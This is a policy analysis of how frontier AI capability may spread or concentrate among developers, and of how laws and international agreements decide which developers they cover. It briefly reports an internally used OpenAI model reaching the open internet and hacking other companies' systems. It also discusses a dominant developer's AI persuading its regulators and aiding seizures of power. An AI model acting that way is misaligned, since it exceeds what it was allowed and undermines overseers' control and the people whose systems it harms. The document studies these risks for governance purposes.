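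Some people think most developers fall short of the frontier almost entirely because they lack chips and money. AI techniques tend to be simple once found, and published papers, conference talk and staff who change jobs give competent engineers a good idea of what to try next. On this view, no company has a secret that others couldn't work out, so as chips get cheaper, many more groups will be able to build whatever the leader builds, even without stealing or distilling anything.

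Reasoning models fit this account well. OpenAI released its first one, o1, in September 2024, and DeepSeek's R1 came close to matching it on some tests about four months later. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took 4 × 10^24 operations to train and guesses that o1 took ten times as many.

Others reply that widespread know-how helps the companies with the most chips. A newcomer with a tenth of the leader's budget could draw level by finding a method that makes training ten times as efficient, but it would need more chips to go further. Epoch AI expects leading companies to have data centres that cost tens of billions of dollars each, and even a newcomer that could raise the money would probably need more than a year to build one. To regain its tenfold lead, the leader would only have to work out the method and finish a training run, which takes about three months.

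A newcomer could keep its advantage by hiding the method until it had built its own data centre, or by renting enough chips to reach that scale sooner. Both would be difficult if the first argument is right that ideas spread easily. Widespread know-how therefore makes it harder for a small developer to profit from a discovery.

Large companies have the better record of developing new methods at the frontier. Epoch AI points out that OpenAI and Google developed modern Transformer-based language models, scaling laws (rules for predicting how performance improves with compute) and reasoning models. Companies with few chips have more reason to risk trying unusual methods, because a failed training run costs them less and a successful method saves them more. DeepSeek found several useful methods this way. But in 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu combined,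 and Epoch AI doubts that new methods, copying and distillation can together make up for a tenfold disadvantage in compute.

If followers can skip the leader's failed approaches, they should spend less on experiments and put a larger share of their research compute into final training runs. Epoch AI looked for this pattern in the accounts that MiniMax and Zhipu (Z.ai) published when they listed their shares in January 2026. MiniMax fit the pattern but Zhipu did not, and with only three companies to compare, Epoch AI calls the evidence inconclusive. Both companies still spent much more on experiments than on final training.

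Two newcomers to the group of leading developers offer conflicting evidence on how much a shortage of chips holds developers back. Amazon already had an enormous number of chips when its Ergo model came within six months of the frontier in December 2026, as one would expect if know-how is common and chips are scarce. Moonshot is harder to explain, because it was only about two months behind despite China's shortage of chips. Distillation may account for some of this, and Moonshot may also use compute more efficiently than outsiders have been able to measure.

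If research were automated, anyone with enough chips could run capable AI researchers, so know-how would be more common and chips would matter more. Epoch AI expects that leading companies could then widen their lead even if their advantage in chips stayed the same.

But automation could also make a small developer's discoveries harder to copy, because fewer employees would know about them. A newcomer might then keep a tenfold improvement secret for the year or more it needs to build a data centre, as long as it doesn't publish the weights or explain how it trained the model. The main risk is that the leader's AI researchers, with ten times as many chips, might find the same method on their own.

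## How rules decide which developers they cover

A rule on frontier AI needs a test for which companies it covers. Existing laws and published proposals use company names, revenue, training compute, measured capability, distance from the frontier, and ownership or use of large data centres. As the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls, a test that covers only the leaders today may cover dozens of followers in two years, or miss a newcomer that reached the same level cheaply.

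### Revenue and training compute

California's law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), classifies developers by training compute and revenue. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations. A large frontier developer also had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Affiliates' revenue counts, so a company can't get under that threshold by moving its laboratory into a small subsidiary.

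New York adopted the same numbers in March 2026, when it amended its own law, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), the amendments take effect on 1 January 2027 and give the state's financial regulator broad power to make and enforce rules.

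In both states, every frontier developer must publish a report when it releases a new model and tell the authorities about critical safety incidents. Only large frontier developers must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk and regularly send the state summaries of the risks from using their models internally. A company funded by investors rather than revenue could therefore build the world's best automated AI researcher, use it only internally, and have almost no obligations to either state until an incident occurred. A government laboratory with no revenue would be in the same position.

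California raised the revenue threshold in SB 53 from $100 million to $500 million partly to address opponents' concerns, according to the State Assembly's analysis of the bill. Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act* reports that New York's law originally covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and $100 million of compute, as well as models distilled from frontier models with more than $5 million of compute. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains that the amendment replaced a compute-based definition of a large developer with California's revenue threshold. The amended text also omits the distillation clause, so a model distilled from a frontier model with $6 million of compute would have counted as a frontier model under the original law but no longer does.

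Under the EU's AI Act, a model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to carry "systemic risk", which brings extra duties, according to guidelines from the European Commission (2025). The EU has no revenue threshold. The extra duties also apply to open-source models, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*.

Compute thresholds are harder to apply when a company starts from another developer's model. According to Slaughter and May's *Long-awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*, the EU's guidelines normally hold a company responsible for a modified model only if the modification took more than a third of the original training compute. If a company used 2 × 10^26 operations to improve an open-weight model that took 10^27 (a fifth of the original compute), the EU would probably not treat it as the provider of a new model, but California would count it as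 a frontier developer. If it used 5 × 10^25 operations, probably neither would cover it, however capable the resulting model.

Small specialised systems also fall below compute thresholds. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* points out that training AlphaFold took only about 10^20 operations, a hundred-thousandth of the EU's threshold, and that similar tools could help someone develop a biological weapon.

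### Names, capability and distance from the frontier

None of these laws lists the developers it covers by name, though that would be the simplest test. *Article 51* of the EU's AI Act comes closest. It lets the Commission designate an individual model, on its own initiative or after a warning from its scientific panel, if the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. The underlying test in EU law is capability, which regulators can assess with benchmarks and other technical tools. High compute only creates a presumption that a model meets that test.

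Rules that name the companies they cover give a government a lot of discretion. Chan, Winter and colleagues warn that badly designed powers over AI research could let a government slow down every company except one it favoured. Naming companies would make this easy, because the government could leave its favourite off the list.

Chan, Winter and colleagues suggest that stronger reporting and auditing duties are most justified for companies whose AI systems are either at the frontier in their ability to do AI research or above some set level of that ability. They don't propose a level, and they acknowledge that choosing one involves trade-offs. A company above the level would remain covered even if it fell behind the leaders.

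Their test could cover a company with mediocre products but an excellent private research system, which a ranking of public models would miss. But regulators would need information from inside the company to apply it. Chan, Winter and colleagues find that current reporting laws either don't adequately cover the use of AI for internal research or don't specify what companies must report about it.

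*How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026) proposes attaching thresholds to risky research activities instead of companies. If automated research crossed a threshold, policy would encourage the company to move chips and staff into safety work or into new uses for existing AI. Nobody would have to predict who will be at the frontier, but someone would have to find out what each company's AI researchers are doing.

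SB 53 gives useful criteria for judging these tests. California's Department of Technology must consider whether a developer can tell before training begins that the law will cover it, whether the test is simple, and whether outsiders can verify the result. Training compute does well on the first two, since developers plan their training runs in advance. Capability does worse, because nobody knows exactly what a model can do until it exists. Distance from the frontier does worst on the first criterion, because a competitor's release can suddenly change whether a developer is covered.

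### Data centres

Rules can also cover developers based on the chips they use. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, examine how states could check one another's compliance with rules on AI development that uses thousands of high-end chips for several months. The chips could be in many places as long as one organisation controlled them. Inspectors would first verify that each known data centre had done the work its operator declared, then look for hidden ones.

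An Nvidia H100, a leading AI chip of 2023, performs up to about 10^15 operations a second. Five thousand of them running for three months at 40% of that speed would perform about 1.6 × 10^25 operations, slightly more than the EU's threshold. Reaching California's threshold of 10^26 in the same time would take about 32,000 chips. Baker and colleagues write that it may be practical to raise their own threshold to hundreds of thousands of chips, since frontier development was already near that scale in early 2025. The threshold needs to be low enough to cover future models that threaten national security, but high enough to avoid inspecting consumer hardware.

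A rule for data-centre owners would cover different companies from a rule for users. Epoch AI's *Data Centers* lists the five largest AI data centres by computing power. Their owners are SpaceXAI, Oracle, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft. OpenAI uses Oracle's, and Anthropic uses Amazon's. A rule that applied only to the owners of these five sites would cover Oracle and Amazon but not OpenAI or Anthropic.

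The most ambitious design based on data centres is Plan A, the recommendation of the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence by a decade. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the agreement would prohibit rapid acceleration driven by automated research, make frontier training centres publish their methods, let several companies in several countries reach similar levels of ability, and allow each side to destroy new chips if the deal broke down. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* describes how the two governments would trace existing chips through sales records and move them to licensed data centres, where each side could send auditors. Any developer that wanted to train a large model would have to use one of these sites, so the agreement would not need a list of developers.

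Plan A estimates that the two governments could trace 98.5% of existing chips, leaving 1.5% untraced. Just the five largest data centres that Epoch AI tracks contain the equivalent of about 4.9 million H100s, and 1.5% of that is about 73,000. A single developer with that many H100s could perform 10^26 operations in about six weeks.

### Fixed and relative tests

A fixed test uses a number that stays the same until somebody changes it, such as 10^25 operations or a particular benchmark score. A relative test has a threshold that shifts as the best developers improve. It might cover the five best developers, or every developer within six months of the best.

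Kumar and Manning forecast that the total number of models above a fixed threshold of 10^26 operations will rise steeply, while the number of new models each year close to the largest model's training compute will hardly change, whatever cutoff counts as close. They expect about seven new models a year with at least a third of that compute and 21 or 22 with at least a thirtieth, though with wide margins of error.

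Fixed compute thresholds become less accurate over time in two ways. As chips get cheaper, more developers cross the threshold, including some far behind the frontier. Better methods also let capable developers stay below it. Epoch AI estimates that the compute required for a given ability falls sixfold each year. At that rate, an ability that takes 10^26 operations today would take less than 10^25 in about 15 months. A company could then match a model that California's rules cover now without reaching even the EU's lower threshold. A fixed capability threshold would still cover that company, but it would also cover every other developer that ever reached the same level.

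Baker and colleagues deliberately avoid defining their threshold by today's leading chips, because industrial computing power may become consumer computing power in a few years. "Thousands of high-end chips" therefore means more operations each year as hardware improves, but the definition doesn't adjust for better methods.

Governments can update fixed thresholds, but they have been slow to do so. The EU's threshold dates from 2023. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that France and Germany pushed to raise it to reduce the burden on their own companies. Experts including Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, supported a revision and a way for companies to rebut the presumption of risk. The Commission can change the threshold without new legislation, but by April 2026 it had not committed to doing so, even though observers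 expected tens of models to pass it within months, according to *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026).

An earlier version of SB 53 would have let California's attorney general adjust who counted as a developer. Legislators replaced this power with yearly recommendations from the Department of Technology, the first due by 1 January 2027. The law's threshold is fixed, but the recommendations are meant to keep its definitions aimed at developers who are "at the frontier", which is a relative standard. SB 53 also states that smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose catastrophic risks in future and may require further legislation.

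### Two, eight and fifty developers

Suppose a rule aims to pause frontier development, so it needs to bind every developer within six months of the leader. There could be two, eight or fifty such developers. In each case, another twenty developers are further behind. All twenty have trained a model using more than 10^26 operations and have reached what counted as frontier ability when governments wrote the rule. Ten of them earn more than $500 million a year, three use at least a tenth of the leader's training compute, and five own large data centres. Five cloud companies also own large data centres but don't build frontier models.

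If two developers are at the frontier, both meet every test, except that one rents its data centres and so fails the ownership test. If there are eight, one has too little revenue, another uses less than a tenth of the leader's compute, and four rent their data centres. If there are fifty, many reached the frontier by copying leading models or building on open ones. Thirty of them have trained a model above 10^26 operations, and twenty of those thirty earn more than $500 million. Of all fifty, ten use at least a tenth of the leader's compute, ten own large data centres, and forty have used thousands of chips for several months.

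All these numbers are invented. The table shows how many frontier developers each test would miss and how many other companies it would cover needlessly.

| Test | Two at the frontier | Eight at the frontier | Fifty at the frontier |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of eight companies named in the rule | 0 missed, 6 needless | 2 missed, 2 needless | 42 missed, 0 needless |
| Revenue above $500 million and a model above 10^26 operations | 0 missed, 10 needless | 1 missed, 10 needless | 30 missed, 10 needless |
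| A model above 10^26 operations | 0 missed, 20 needless | 0 missed, 20 needless | 20 missed, 20 needless |
| Fixed level of ability | 0 missed, 20 needless | 0 missed, 20 needless | 0 missed, 20 needless |
| At least a tenth of the leader's training compute | 0 missed, 3 needless | 1 missed, 3 needless | 40 missed, 3 needless |
| Within six months of the leader | 0 missed, 0 needless | 0 missed, 0 needless | 0 missed, 0 needless |
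| Owns a large data centre | 1 missed, 10 needless | 4 missed, 10 needless | 40 missed, 10 needless |
| Uses thousands of chips for several months | 0 missed, 20 needless | 0 missed, 20 needless | 10 missed, 20 needless |

(The first row assumes that two newcomers have replaced two of the named companies when eight are at the frontier.)

Most of the tests work fairly well when few developers are at the frontier. Their main fault in that case is that they burden companies that have fallen behind, which a regulator can fix with exemptions. When fifty developers are at the frontier, the tests based on money and hardware miss many of them, because copying lets a developer get there with little of either. California's combination of revenue and compute misses 30 of the fifty. A test based on a fixed level of ability misses none, but regulators would have to supervise seventy companies. The test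 proposed by Chan, Winter and colleagues would give the same result if research ability tracked general ability, since a company has to meet only one of its two conditions.

The six-month test makes no errors only because the example defines the frontier in the same way. In practice, a regulator who relied on public scores could miss one of only two frontier developers if that developer kept its best model private. A rule based on rank instead of distance, such as one covering the top five developers, would include three needlessly when only two were at the frontier and miss 45 when fifty were.

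Whether covering a developer is needless depends on the rule's purpose. If the rule is meant to control an ability that is dangerous in anyone's hands, such as designing biological weapons, and the fixed level marks that ability, then the rule should cover the twenty followers too. The fixed level then covers exactly the right developers in all three cases, but the six-month test misses all twenty followers in each.

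### Companies and the states that host them

An international agreement binds governments, which then have to control the companies on their territory. Baker and colleagues therefore treat a government as a party that can prove its compliance by constraining its own companies. An agreement could correctly identify every frontier developer and still fail because one of them was in a country that hadn't signed.

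The number of countries with frontier developers may therefore matter more than the number of developers. A new developer in a country that has signed the agreement gives that country's regulator one more company to inspect, but a new developer anywhere else means another government has to sign, and it can refuse or demand something in return. Fifty developers in the United States and China would require two signatures, while eight developers in eight countries would require eight. If every government insisted on checking the others itself, there would be one pair of governments checking each other in the first case and 28 pairs in the second. If the only developers were two companies in the United States, American law would be enough, although other governments might still want proof that it was working.

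An international agency could replace many of these separate checks. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) proposes national rules based on compute, with an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency to harmonise and monitor them. An agreement on advanced chips, modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, would support the agency.

Computing power is currently concentrated in a few states. According to Chatham House's *Trump's AI Action Plan seeks customers, not partners* (2025), the United States had about three-quarters of the world's AI supercomputer performance in 2025. The EU's planned "gigafactories" and France's own projects would together provide perhaps 2% of global computing power once running in 2027. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) expects America's biggest technology companies to spend about $670 billion on computing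 clusters in 2026, compared with almost $1 trillion on data centres worldwide.

Several proposals therefore begin with the United States and China. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a coalition led by the two countries that would restrict both the scale of training and dangerous research. Plan A also starts with these two countries and, according to Rodriguez and Cox (2026), would later include every state with a major AI programme or a part of the chip supply chain. Fist and colleagues want the United States to work with China on guidelines for rapid AI progress. They also want countries with national AI institutes to cooperate on managing the risks of automated research.

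It can be unclear which state hosts a developer. If a Chinese company trained a model on American-designed chips in a rented data centre in Malaysia, China could regulate the company, Malaysia could inspect the building, and the United States could restrict the supply of chips. China would have to sign up to a rule that applied to companies, and Malaysia to one that applied to data centres.

A state can also regulate foreign companies through its market. New York's law applies to any frontier model developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state, wherever the developer has its headquarters. It therefore covers a model that a foreign company sells to New Yorkers, but not one that a company builds and runs entirely elsewhere for its own research. The more developers reserve their best AI systems for internal research, the less a government can do without the cooperation of the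 state where those systems run.

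## Which outcome would upset international rules more

Suppose that in 2027 the United States and China agree to limit automated AI research, and their agreement names the eight developers then at the frontier. A change in who builds frontier AI would upset the agreement if it stopped the agreement from doing its job even though both governments kept their word. Five questions help to compare how badly spread and concentration would upset it:

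1. How far does the coverage move, meaning how many developers and host states would the agreement have to add or drop?
2. How fast does it move, compared with the time governments take to amend an agreement?
3. Can governments see the change as it happens?
4. Can anyone reverse it?
5. Would the agreement still achieve its purpose if nobody amended it?

A large change in the number of frontier developers can harm the agreement less than a small one. If six of the eight developers fell behind, the agreement would still bind the two still at the frontier. But it might fail if just one more developer reached the frontier in a country that hadn't signed.

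The answers also depend on the agreement's purpose. It might aim to contain a danger that begins once anyone has AI with a certain ability, such as guiding a novice through making a biological weapon. It might instead aim to control how fast the leaders advance and to stop any of them from dominating the rest.

### Why spread might be worse

The signatories can exempt a developer that falls behind, but adding a newcomer may require the consent of a government that had no part in the original agreement. Newcomers could also arrive faster than governments can amend the agreement, since the number of developers at GPT-5's level rose from one to ten in only a year.

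A rule against a threshold danger can fail if a single developer refuses to follow it. Chan, Winter and colleagues point out that AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine, distribute it and give it to each recipient. One developer without safeguards could therefore cause harm that the other developers' precautions would do little to repair.

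The chance of full compliance falls quickly as the number of developers grows. If each developer has a 95% chance of complying, independently of the others, the chance that all comply is 90% with two developers, 66% with eight and 8% with fifty. To match the 90% chance for two developers, each of the fifty would need a 99.8% chance of complying.

In *Why Cooperate?* (2007), the economist Scott Barrett calls these "weakest link" goods because everyone's protection depends on whoever contributes least. The standard example is smallpox, whose last natural outbreak ended in Somalia in 1977. Every country had to keep vaccinating as long as the disease survived in any other. Barrett is fairly hopeful about such goods because each country wants to do its part as long as the others do theirs. The main obstacle is therefore often that a state lacks the means to contribute, and richer states have good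 reason to pay for its share.

Some of this would carry over to AI, since a government that wanted to supervise its developers but had no qualified inspectors could borrow them from another country. But a state that hosts an unregulated developer may gain customers, investment and military capabilities, whereas no country gained anything by keeping smallpox. Rules on AI therefore need to deal with states that are unwilling to enforce them as well as states that are unable to.

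Open weights make the damage permanent, because governments cannot recall a model by agreement once people have downloaded it. Fogelson and colleagues suggest that if AI abilities spread widely, governments may have to enforce rules through hardware, which would take substantial new technology and political will.

### Why concentration might be worse

In an agreement, each party accepts limits because the others do. A developer two months ahead of its nearest rival gains a lot if that rival agrees to slow down, because it can then slow down too without losing its place. A developer that is years ahead and extending its lead gains little from anyone else's restraint, and the same is true of the state that hosts it.

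Even supporters of slower development can be reluctant to give up a lead. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic CEO Amodei (2026) calls for limits on how fast AI improves itself, but rejects a pause partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He wants the United States to coordinate with China on safety while keeping its own export controls on chips. China would have to accept limits on its research without getting the chips that would let it catch up.

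A state about to fall behind might attack first, so Chan, Winter and colleagues suggest that governments clarify in advance whether and how they would deter a rival from expanding its automated research. This might prevent a misunderstanding, but governments would also have to negotiate limits on research while each side prepared to use force.

Even an agreement that correctly lists the dominant developer could be unenforceable if nobody is able to penalise that developer. Chan, Winter and colleagues argue that checks within and between states work only while no actor can vastly out-think and out-execute the others. A developer with exclusive access to a far better system could use it to persuade the officials who were supposed to regulate it. In the longer run, a government that automated its main functions would need fewer people's cooperation to seize or keep power.

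Governments might not know how far ahead the leader was. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Seventeen expected companies or governments to increasingly keep systems with advanced coding or research abilities for internal use. Researchers mentioned the competitive advantage of doing so in 12 interviews, and the need to divide limited chips between customers and a company's own research in ten. But in ten interviews, researchers thought the need for revenue would push companies to release their models. The sample was small and not random, and only 25 of the 182 people invited took part.

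Outsiders still rely largely on what companies choose to tell them. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic disclosed that unreleased Claude models had found a new attack on the mathematics behind new encryption standards, according to VandeHei and Allen (2026) in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*. The attack needs an impractical amount of computing power, but it alarmed cryptographers enough that they formed an emergency review group. Earlier that year, an OpenAI model in internal use had reached the open internet and hacked into other companies' systems. Fist and colleagues found that neither California's law nor New York's would have required OpenAI to report this.

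### Few parties or many

People who think spread is worse reply that concentration at least leaves fewer parties to persuade. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI labs, which rarely agree on anything, all endorsed a slower pace of development within nine hours on 12 September 2026. Fifty companies in twenty countries could hardly have done the same. A government can also act quickly against a few companies on its own territory. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks in the summer to comply with American export controls, and that officials made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6.

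But the September statements were easy to make because they bound nobody. The labs signed a voluntary accord at the White House later that month, but VandeHei and Allen found no new laws and no real enforcement eleven weeks after the first call. The export controls are better evidence, but they show only what a government can do to companies that depend on it, not whether it would accept limits on those companies for the sake of other countries.

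People who fear concentration reply that many parties can restrain one another. Chan, Winter and colleagues accept that the spread of AI abilities could help preserve checks on power. A state with nearly equal AI systems could test the leading state's claims, look for signs of cheating and retaliate if it found any. The computer scientist Konwinski argues in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* that safety depends on error correction, which works best when many people can examine a technology and challenge its makers. Konwinski proposes a research commons, funded by governments and philanthropists, with enough computing power to work at the frontier.

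Mutual restraint can stop one developer from dominating the others, but it does not protect against a danger that any one capable actor can cause. If a small developer's model helps somebody release a virus, forty other developers with equally good models can do little to help the victims. Deterrence also requires a culprit who can be identified and has something to lose, and a person who downloads a model and runs it in private may be impossible to trace.

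Some defences are what Barrett calls "single best effort" goods, which need only one capable contributor. If one developer's AI finds a flaw in widely used software, the repair can protect everyone who installs it. A leader far ahead could find such flaws before its followers could exploit them. But the protection depends on hospitals, power companies and small firms installing the repair, and attackers will look for those that haven't.

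### What a race does to safety

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled how the number of competitors affects risk in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). Several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a level of skill, which is a matter of luck, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. A team's score is

score = skill − safety

The team with the highest score wins, and the probability that its AI is safe equals the level of safety it chose. If the AI is unsafe, the result is a disaster for everybody. A team values its own safe victory at 1, a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0, where e stands for enmity. If e is 1, a team considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

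When every team knows how skilled the others are, the leader's best choice is

safety = lead over the second team ÷ e

up to a maximum of 1. Suppose the lead is 0.2 and e is 0.5, so that the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4. The second team could win only by cutting its own safety to just under 0.2, which would give it a value of about 0.2. Letting the leader win is worth 0.4 × 0.5, which is also 0.2, so it has no reason to try. If the leader were any more careful, the second team would cut its precautions and overtake it.

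The gap between the best two teams is usually smaller when there are more teams. The table shows the average chance of disaster when e is 0.5 and each team's skill is equally likely to fall anywhere in the stated range. Skill matters more relative to cutting corners in the wider range.

| Teams | Skill between 0 and 0.5 | Skill between 0 and 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 67% | 23% |
| 8 | 89% | 59% |
| 50 | 98% | 92% |

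A single team with no rivals would take every precaution, so on these assumptions spread is clearly more dangerous than concentration. The result changes if each team knows only its own skill. The least skilled teams then take the most risks, and one of them is less likely to win in a larger field. If skill matters enough, adding teams can therefore make the race safer.

The model also implies that teams take more risks as they learn more about one another. Inspections might therefore increase risk-taking, because a developer could learn from the reports that a rival is close behind. But teams in the model can't make agreements, and inspections would let developers trust an agreement.

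When teams' skills are public, the number of teams affects the risk only by changing the size of the leader's lead. If the top two teams are separated by 0.05, the chance of disaster is 90%, however many others trail behind them. If frontier development narrowed to two evenly matched companies, they would therefore be as reckless as two evenly matched leaders of a crowded field. The leader can be careful without risking its lead only when it is far ahead, and that is also when it has the least reason to sign an international agreement.

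Some companies already argue against slowing down alone. *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement* (Nolan, 2026) reported that in February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment never to train a model unless it could guarantee in advance that its safety measures were adequate. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, said that stopping alone while competitors pressed ahead "wouldn't actually help anyone". *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026) reported a growing view among AI developers that no lab could risk slowing down alone.

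The model has a single race with a single winner, so it leaves out a case that matters for the comparison, in which followers reach the same dangerous ability a year later. It also counts a safe victory as good for the world no matter who wins, but people who fear concentration are worried about what the winner would do next.

### Applying the five questions

Spread would upset the agreement in the example more than concentration would. It could raise the number of developers the agreement would need to cover from eight to fifty, and the number of host states from two to a dozen or more, whereas concentration could remove at most seven developers and one state. If nobody amended the agreement, its list would still include every frontier developer after concentration but would miss most of them after spread.

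Both changes are hard to reverse. Published weights stay available, and Sytsma's simulations suggest that governments can rarely close a self-reinforcing lead if they wait until it is large.

Concentration is harder to detect than spread. Newcomers usually want customers, so they publish their scores and sell their models, while a leader can extend its lead using systems it keeps private. It isn't clear which would happen faster. Dozens of developers could start from the same open model within weeks of its release, and a leader that had fully automated its research could make years of progress in a few months.

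For an agreement meant to prevent domination, however, concentration could do more harm than spread. The arrival of forty new developers would mainly threaten the agreement's list of names, and the agreement could survive because the newcomers would make domination less likely. If one developer pulled far ahead, the list would still be correct, but the agreement could fail completely because its most important party might no longer be willing to obey it.

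### The pacing proposals of 2026

Most people who campaigned for slower AI development in 2026 focused more on what developers should do than on which developers would have to do it. On 28 July, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter asking the American government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately pacing automated AI development. The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*). Anthropic and OpenAI officially endorsed the letter, which asked only for the ability to slow down later, not for an immediate slowdown. More than 1,300 people eventually signed.

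Fist and colleagues object that "pacing" could mean many different policies. Their own proposal applies only if automated research crosses a set threshold. People who disagree about whether a dangerous acceleration is coming could still agree on the proposal, because those who don't expect one would expect the rule never to apply. Even if the rule did apply, paced automated research might improve AI much faster than developers do today.

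In September, the lawmakers who led the writing of what they called the three strongest state laws on frontier AI urged all frontier labs to establish a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework", in a statement on the New York State Assembly website (2026). An agreement among companies could start sooner than a treaty, but any newcomer could decline to join.

Amodei's November essay proposes legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators working inside the labs, a speed limit on AI systems that improve their successors, and controls on the pace of frontier development. The speed limit would make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build the next one. According to *AI: Pacing 2.0* (Parekh, 2026), the government could also block a model's training, even if the company meant to use the model only internally. Amodei prefers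 capability thresholds to limits on computing power, and wants other countries to adopt the same principles.

The Straits Times reported in *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) that Anthropic has adopted a waiting period of only 14 days for itself, which it may lengthen. Anthropic also postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January 2027.

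The right length for a wait depends heavily on who else has to observe it. Moonshot began selling Kimi K3.1 Pro 52 days after Anthropic released a model of similar ability. Suppose each company would otherwise start using its model for research on the day of release. If American law made Anthropic wait 60 to 90 days and Chinese law required no wait, Moonshot would start 8 to 38 days before Anthropic. With a 14-day wait, Anthropic would still start 38 days before Moonshot. (Anthropic probably uses its models internally before releasing them, which would lengthen its lead.) A developer eight months ahead could wait 90 days and still start five months before its nearest rival. One country's law might therefore be enough to slow frontier development when a single developer is far ahead, but when several are close together, every country with a frontier developer would have to agree.

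Other leading companies announced their positions on the same day as Amodei. OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed shared limits on how capable AI may become relative to people, which developers would raise only after proving that their safeguards work. Parekh points out that their plan gives governments no role and has no means of enforcement. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed British prime minister Andy Burnham's call for a global pact to keep humans in control of AI.

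David Sacks, co-chair of President Trump's council on science and technology, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that protect established companies from competition. According to VandeHei and Allen, Sacks argued that big labs can afford the fixed costs of compliance, but that the rules wouldn't work for the many small custom models that businesses use. Safety advocates have long argued that small models can be dangerous too, especially if people can download them and remove their safeguards.

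This objection is weaker if only a few rich companies build models above the threshold, because they can afford the costs. But as training gets cheaper, some developers above a fixed threshold will be small, and the same paperwork could help the largest companies keep others out. Fist and colleagues therefore want any policy to avoid penalising cautious developers or concentrating power in a few companies.

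The researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed also disagreed about capability thresholds. One said that the more concrete a threshold becomes, the less it has to do with the danger people worry about. A score on a particular test is easy to check, but a company could pass or fail the test for reasons unrelated to a runaway acceleration. Another warned that a threshold could hold back useful work if set too early and would be useless if set too late. Several preferred mandatory reporting, which would at least show governments whether the number of leading developers was growing or shrinking.

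### Two leaders and dozens of followers

Concentration and diffusion could upset international rules at the same time. For example, one American and one Chinese developer could be three years ahead of everyone else while forty more developers in fifteen other countries have models able to guide a novice through making a biological weapon. Fogelson and colleagues expect something like this pattern, with concentration in some areas and diffusion in others.

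The situation calls for two sets of rules, because a single agreement would work badly. An agreement that covered only the two leaders would leave forty dangerous models unregulated. One that applied the same duties to all 42 developers would impose waiting periods on companies whose research posed no risk of runaway acceleration. It would also need seventeen governments to consent to urgent limits that concerned only two of them.

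| | Rules for the leaders | Rules for everyone past the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | 2 | 42 |
| Host states | 2 | 17 |
| Test for coverage | ability to do AI research, or distance ahead of others | fixed level of dangerous ability |
| Main duties | waiting periods, inspectors inside the labs, reports on private models | safety tests before sale or publication, safeguards against misuse, protection against theft |
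| Main way to fail | hidden progress, or one leader refusing | one holdout, or one set of published weights |

The leaders' rules would have to limit how fast the two developers advanced. Chan, Winter and colleagues list one option for governments, a cap on how much capabilities may increase within a given period. The United States and China could start with simpler measures, such as a hotline for reporting AI incidents. According to Amodei, the White House had taken steps to set one up by November 2026. The fifteen other governments would want some assurance that the two leaders weren't cooperating at their expense, such as the right to send observers. The rules would also need a way to admit a third developer that closed most of the gap with the leaders.

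The wider set of rules couldn't rely on developers alone, because some of the dangerous weights would already be public. Governments would also need defences that work no matter who has the model. They could require companies that make synthetic DNA to screen their orders, and they could pay for better vaccines and treatments, which Chan, Winter and colleagues recommend. A government could start on such defences without waiting for every other country to agree.

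Each set of rules would affect the other. The leaders will probably discover the next dangerous ability years before the followers do, and inspectors in their labs could warn the other fifteen governments in time to prepare. But followers could also learn from a detailed warning what to look for. Slowing the leaders would also narrow their lead, leaving less time between the warning and the followers reaching the same ability.

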